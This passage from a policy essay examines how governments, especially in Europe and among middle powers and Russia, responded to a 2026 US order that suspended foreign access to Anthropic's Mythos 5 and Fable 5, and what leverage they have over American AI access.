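On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order against foreign access that led it to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

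The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had used it to find a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that nearly all new releases would stop if officials recalled every company's models over problems this small.

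The administration first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised to work more closely with the government and assign research teams to its concerns. Foreign customers regained access, but Washington now had more influence over what they would get next. It had also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

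The order was probably not an attempt to punish allies. The law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks officials may have wanted to block Fable for Americans too and used export controls because they were available. The motive is only partly reassuring for a country that depends on American models, because an order aimed at something else can still cut off its access without warning.

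#### How governments reacted

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. President Macron looked for a practical way around the order, and at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June he led talks with other leaders and AI executives about supplying the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

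European researchers agreed that the suspension was a warning but disagreed about what to do about it. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a large joint investment in European models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, data centre investments and credible trade threats. Meta's spending supports Röttger's view. Shamir notes that the company planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

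The immediate harm was small. Shamir, writing a week into the suspension, pointed out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available, open-weight models were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public services. The same order would do much more damage if open-weight models were two years behind and hospitals or power companies relied on the suspended model.

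Some later events look like responses to the suspension but may not be. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing a safer kind of AI, and supported a merger between the Canadian AI company Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. But Shamir had already cited the merger one week after the suspension, so the suspension can hardly have caused it. The LawZero money is also tiny by frontier standards. Even the full amount would cover less than a week of the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays to rent computing power from Colossus, a data centre built by xAI.

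Britain was also slow to respond. Shortly before Burnham became prime minister in July, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that the suspension had alarmed many thinkers outside the United States, but that AI was not a priority for Burnham's team. AI became a priority in the autumn, when Britain's own testers reported that AI systems might soon improve themselves and cyberattacks disrupted public services.

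### Countries between two blocs

Many governments are trying to keep access to both American and Chinese AI. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, while China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Kazakhstan can offer minerals and cheap electricity, and has signed a data centre deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia. Indonesia, which has nickel and copper, also wants to work with both sides.

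The State Department has warned that countries can't be trusted members of Pax Silica while they take a substantive part in rival projects. Kyle Chan thinks these "swing countries" have some bargaining power because China needs to win them over. A much larger American lead would probably reduce that power, because China would have less to offer if its models fell far behind, and Washington could demand exclusive loyalty while offering less in return.

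The Gulf states are also hedging. In September, the Saudi start-up Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, but Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates hosts a large data centre in the American Stargate project, but its government has also joined a call for international control of frontier AI. Hosting chips gives these states some leverage, because American companies need power and space for their data centres and could lose expensive hardware in a dispute.

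Evidence about the large Asian democracies is thinner. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a Japanese professor, told Business Standard that Japan is closely aligned with the United States but won't reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". This is his own judgment, not government policy. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global AI compact and open-source technology in November 2025, according to Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. That was seven months before the suspension, so the speech can't show how India reacted to it. South Korea makes important parts of the chip supply chain, which gives it bargaining power but doesn't show how its government would use it.

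### Pressing for common rules

On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal organised by Norway and Finland. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the signatories, who include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents and explore an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability. Norway's prime minister compared such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*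 (2026).

The comparison is generous at this stage. The appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were also not among the original signatories, though Britain soon showed that a state can decline to sign without opposing the idea.

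#### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
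- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These aims resemble the September appeal, but the G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach the leading AI companies. Their membership is also the main obstacle, because the G20 works by consensus and President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Trump and Xi have agreed to discuss incidents and testing, so weaker versions of the second and third aims may be possible. The first would be much harder to define, and none of the four directly limits how capable a model can be.

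Timing is another problem. Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact in November 2027, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher that same year. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The AI Security Institute so plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

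The institute may be Britain's best source of influence. It has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, and developers already use its testers. But this influence also depends on American permission. The institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the June order covered every foreign national, which would include British testers. If Washington shut them out of the best models, Britain would find it much harder to judge whether those models were safe.

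### Whether middle powers have leverage

In February 2026, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advised middle powers to compete at adapting other countries' frontier AI to their own governments and economies. This advice makes sense as long as middle powers have access to that AI. After June, more of the debate was about how they could make the United States reluctant to cut off their access.

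The best example of possible leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control other important stages of chip production. Winter-Levy and colleagues think this kind of leverage is useful in almost every scenario and most valuable when AI advances quickly and the gap is large. Shamir also sees leverage in data centres, since American companies are short of computing power and might hesitate to lose European sites and customers.

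*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes a bolder plan, in which several countries jointly fund a frontier company and accept that it may never make a profit, just as they buy warplanes without expecting a profit. Leicht thinks the United States might respond with tariffs, less intelligence sharing or a ban on Nvidia chips. The coalition would then have to threaten to withhold supplies such as ASML's machines.

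The two threats would take effect at very different speeds. Washington can switch off a model overnight, while a halt to Dutch exports would leave American companies with the chips they already had and mainly reduce how many new ones they could buy in later years. A coalition would also have to stay united while its members lost trade and military support, and countries that rely on American troops would be under great pressure to give in.

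ASML's history also casts doubt on whether the Netherlands could use the company as leverage against the United States. American pressure already keeps ASML from selling its best machines to China, so its monopoly has so far served American policy. Programmable Mutter's *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* explains that the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would also restrict sales of ASML's older machines, and that China could retaliate by withholding rare-earth metals. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has raised concerns about the bill with Trump, according to RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*. If the Netherlands can't win that dispute, a Dutch threat to cut off ASML's American customers would not be very believable.

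Hosting data centres has a similar weakness. A reader replying to Shamir's article pointed out that the June order worked because Anthropic has to obey American law wherever its servers are. A host country could seize the chips, but it wouldn't have permission to use the model. The economist Cristina Caffarra goes further in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), arguing that tying European industry to American AI companies would deepen Europe's dependence.

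Allies also have political leverage, because the United States wants their help against China. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that they trade this help for guaranteed access to frontier AI and military technology, but doubts that a country like Britain could do much if Washington refused. This leverage is strongest in a close race. If the American lead grew to two years, Washington would still need Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, but might see much less need for allies' political support. Middle powers therefore have a reason to negotiate access soon, while the United States still worries about losing.

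American allies would do better together than alone, if only because Washington could otherwise offer each a separate deal. Canada's AI minister has called for coalitions of like-minded countries, and *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott 2026) supports a proposed charter between Canada and the European Union. Neither idea yet commits members to share the losses if the United States retaliates against one of them, and a threat would probably need that commitment to be believable.

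### Russia

Vladimir Putin once said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. But at a Moscow conference on 26 November 2026, he said that even the latest generation of AI doesn't guarantee technological superiority, according to TASS's *President Putin’s key statements at AI Journey conference*. He also questioned whether the huge investments in frontier models would pay off, as Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports. Both outlets belong to the Russian state, and this view is convenient for a country that has fallen far behind. Still, his remarks suggest that he isn't preparing the public for an attempt to catch up.

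His clearest fear was that Russia would depend on foreign software. He warned that foreigners could press a "button" to stop Russian systems from working, or secretly use the software for their own purposes. He wants Russia to develop its own foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products, and ordered work on large and small nuclear plants to power AI.

Russia has little basis for developing frontier AI. To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy* reports that the best Russian model ranked only 25th on a Russian-language leaderboard, and says the war in Ukraine and Western sanctions derailed the country's plans. Most of its major models are built on foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Gateway House, an Indian think tank, is more positive and credits sanctions with encouraging self-reliance.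 It values Russia's AI market at $6.3 billion in 2025, while bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* puts the market for AI software at about $318 million. The two estimates probably cover different things, but neither is large enough to support a frontier developer.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia isn't in the frontier race. It adapts open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and China's Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. Russia's computing target for 2030 is one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second. That equals roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the usual measure for AI, or perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 by the stricter measure for scientific computing. Either is far less than Huawei has at Horinger alone.

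The American lead matters less to Russia than whether others keep publishing good models. Russia would suffer if China restricted its best models, as Beijing proposed in October. Being a founding member of China's AI organisation gives Russia some protection but doesn't guarantee access to closed models. Small models on drones may also be enough for much of what the Russian army wants on the battlefield.

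Nuclear weapons give Russia a kind of security that most states behind the leaders in AI lack. Putin's remarks about software and dependence don't indicate whether Russian strategists fear that AI could undermine that security. Writing by Russian officers and nuclear specialists would be a much better guide.

Russia's reaction to American missile defences suggests that its leaders might worry about American gains in AI. When Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in 2018, he described them as an answer to those defences, which were far too weak to stop a Russian attack. A government that responded so strongly to a limited system could also react to the mere prospect of AI making missile defence work. Russia couldn't respond by racing to build frontier AI, so it would be more likely to add weapons, make them harder to find, or sabotage American projects. It would also have less to lose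 than China if it and the United States began sabotaging each other's AI, because it has no frontier industry to protect.
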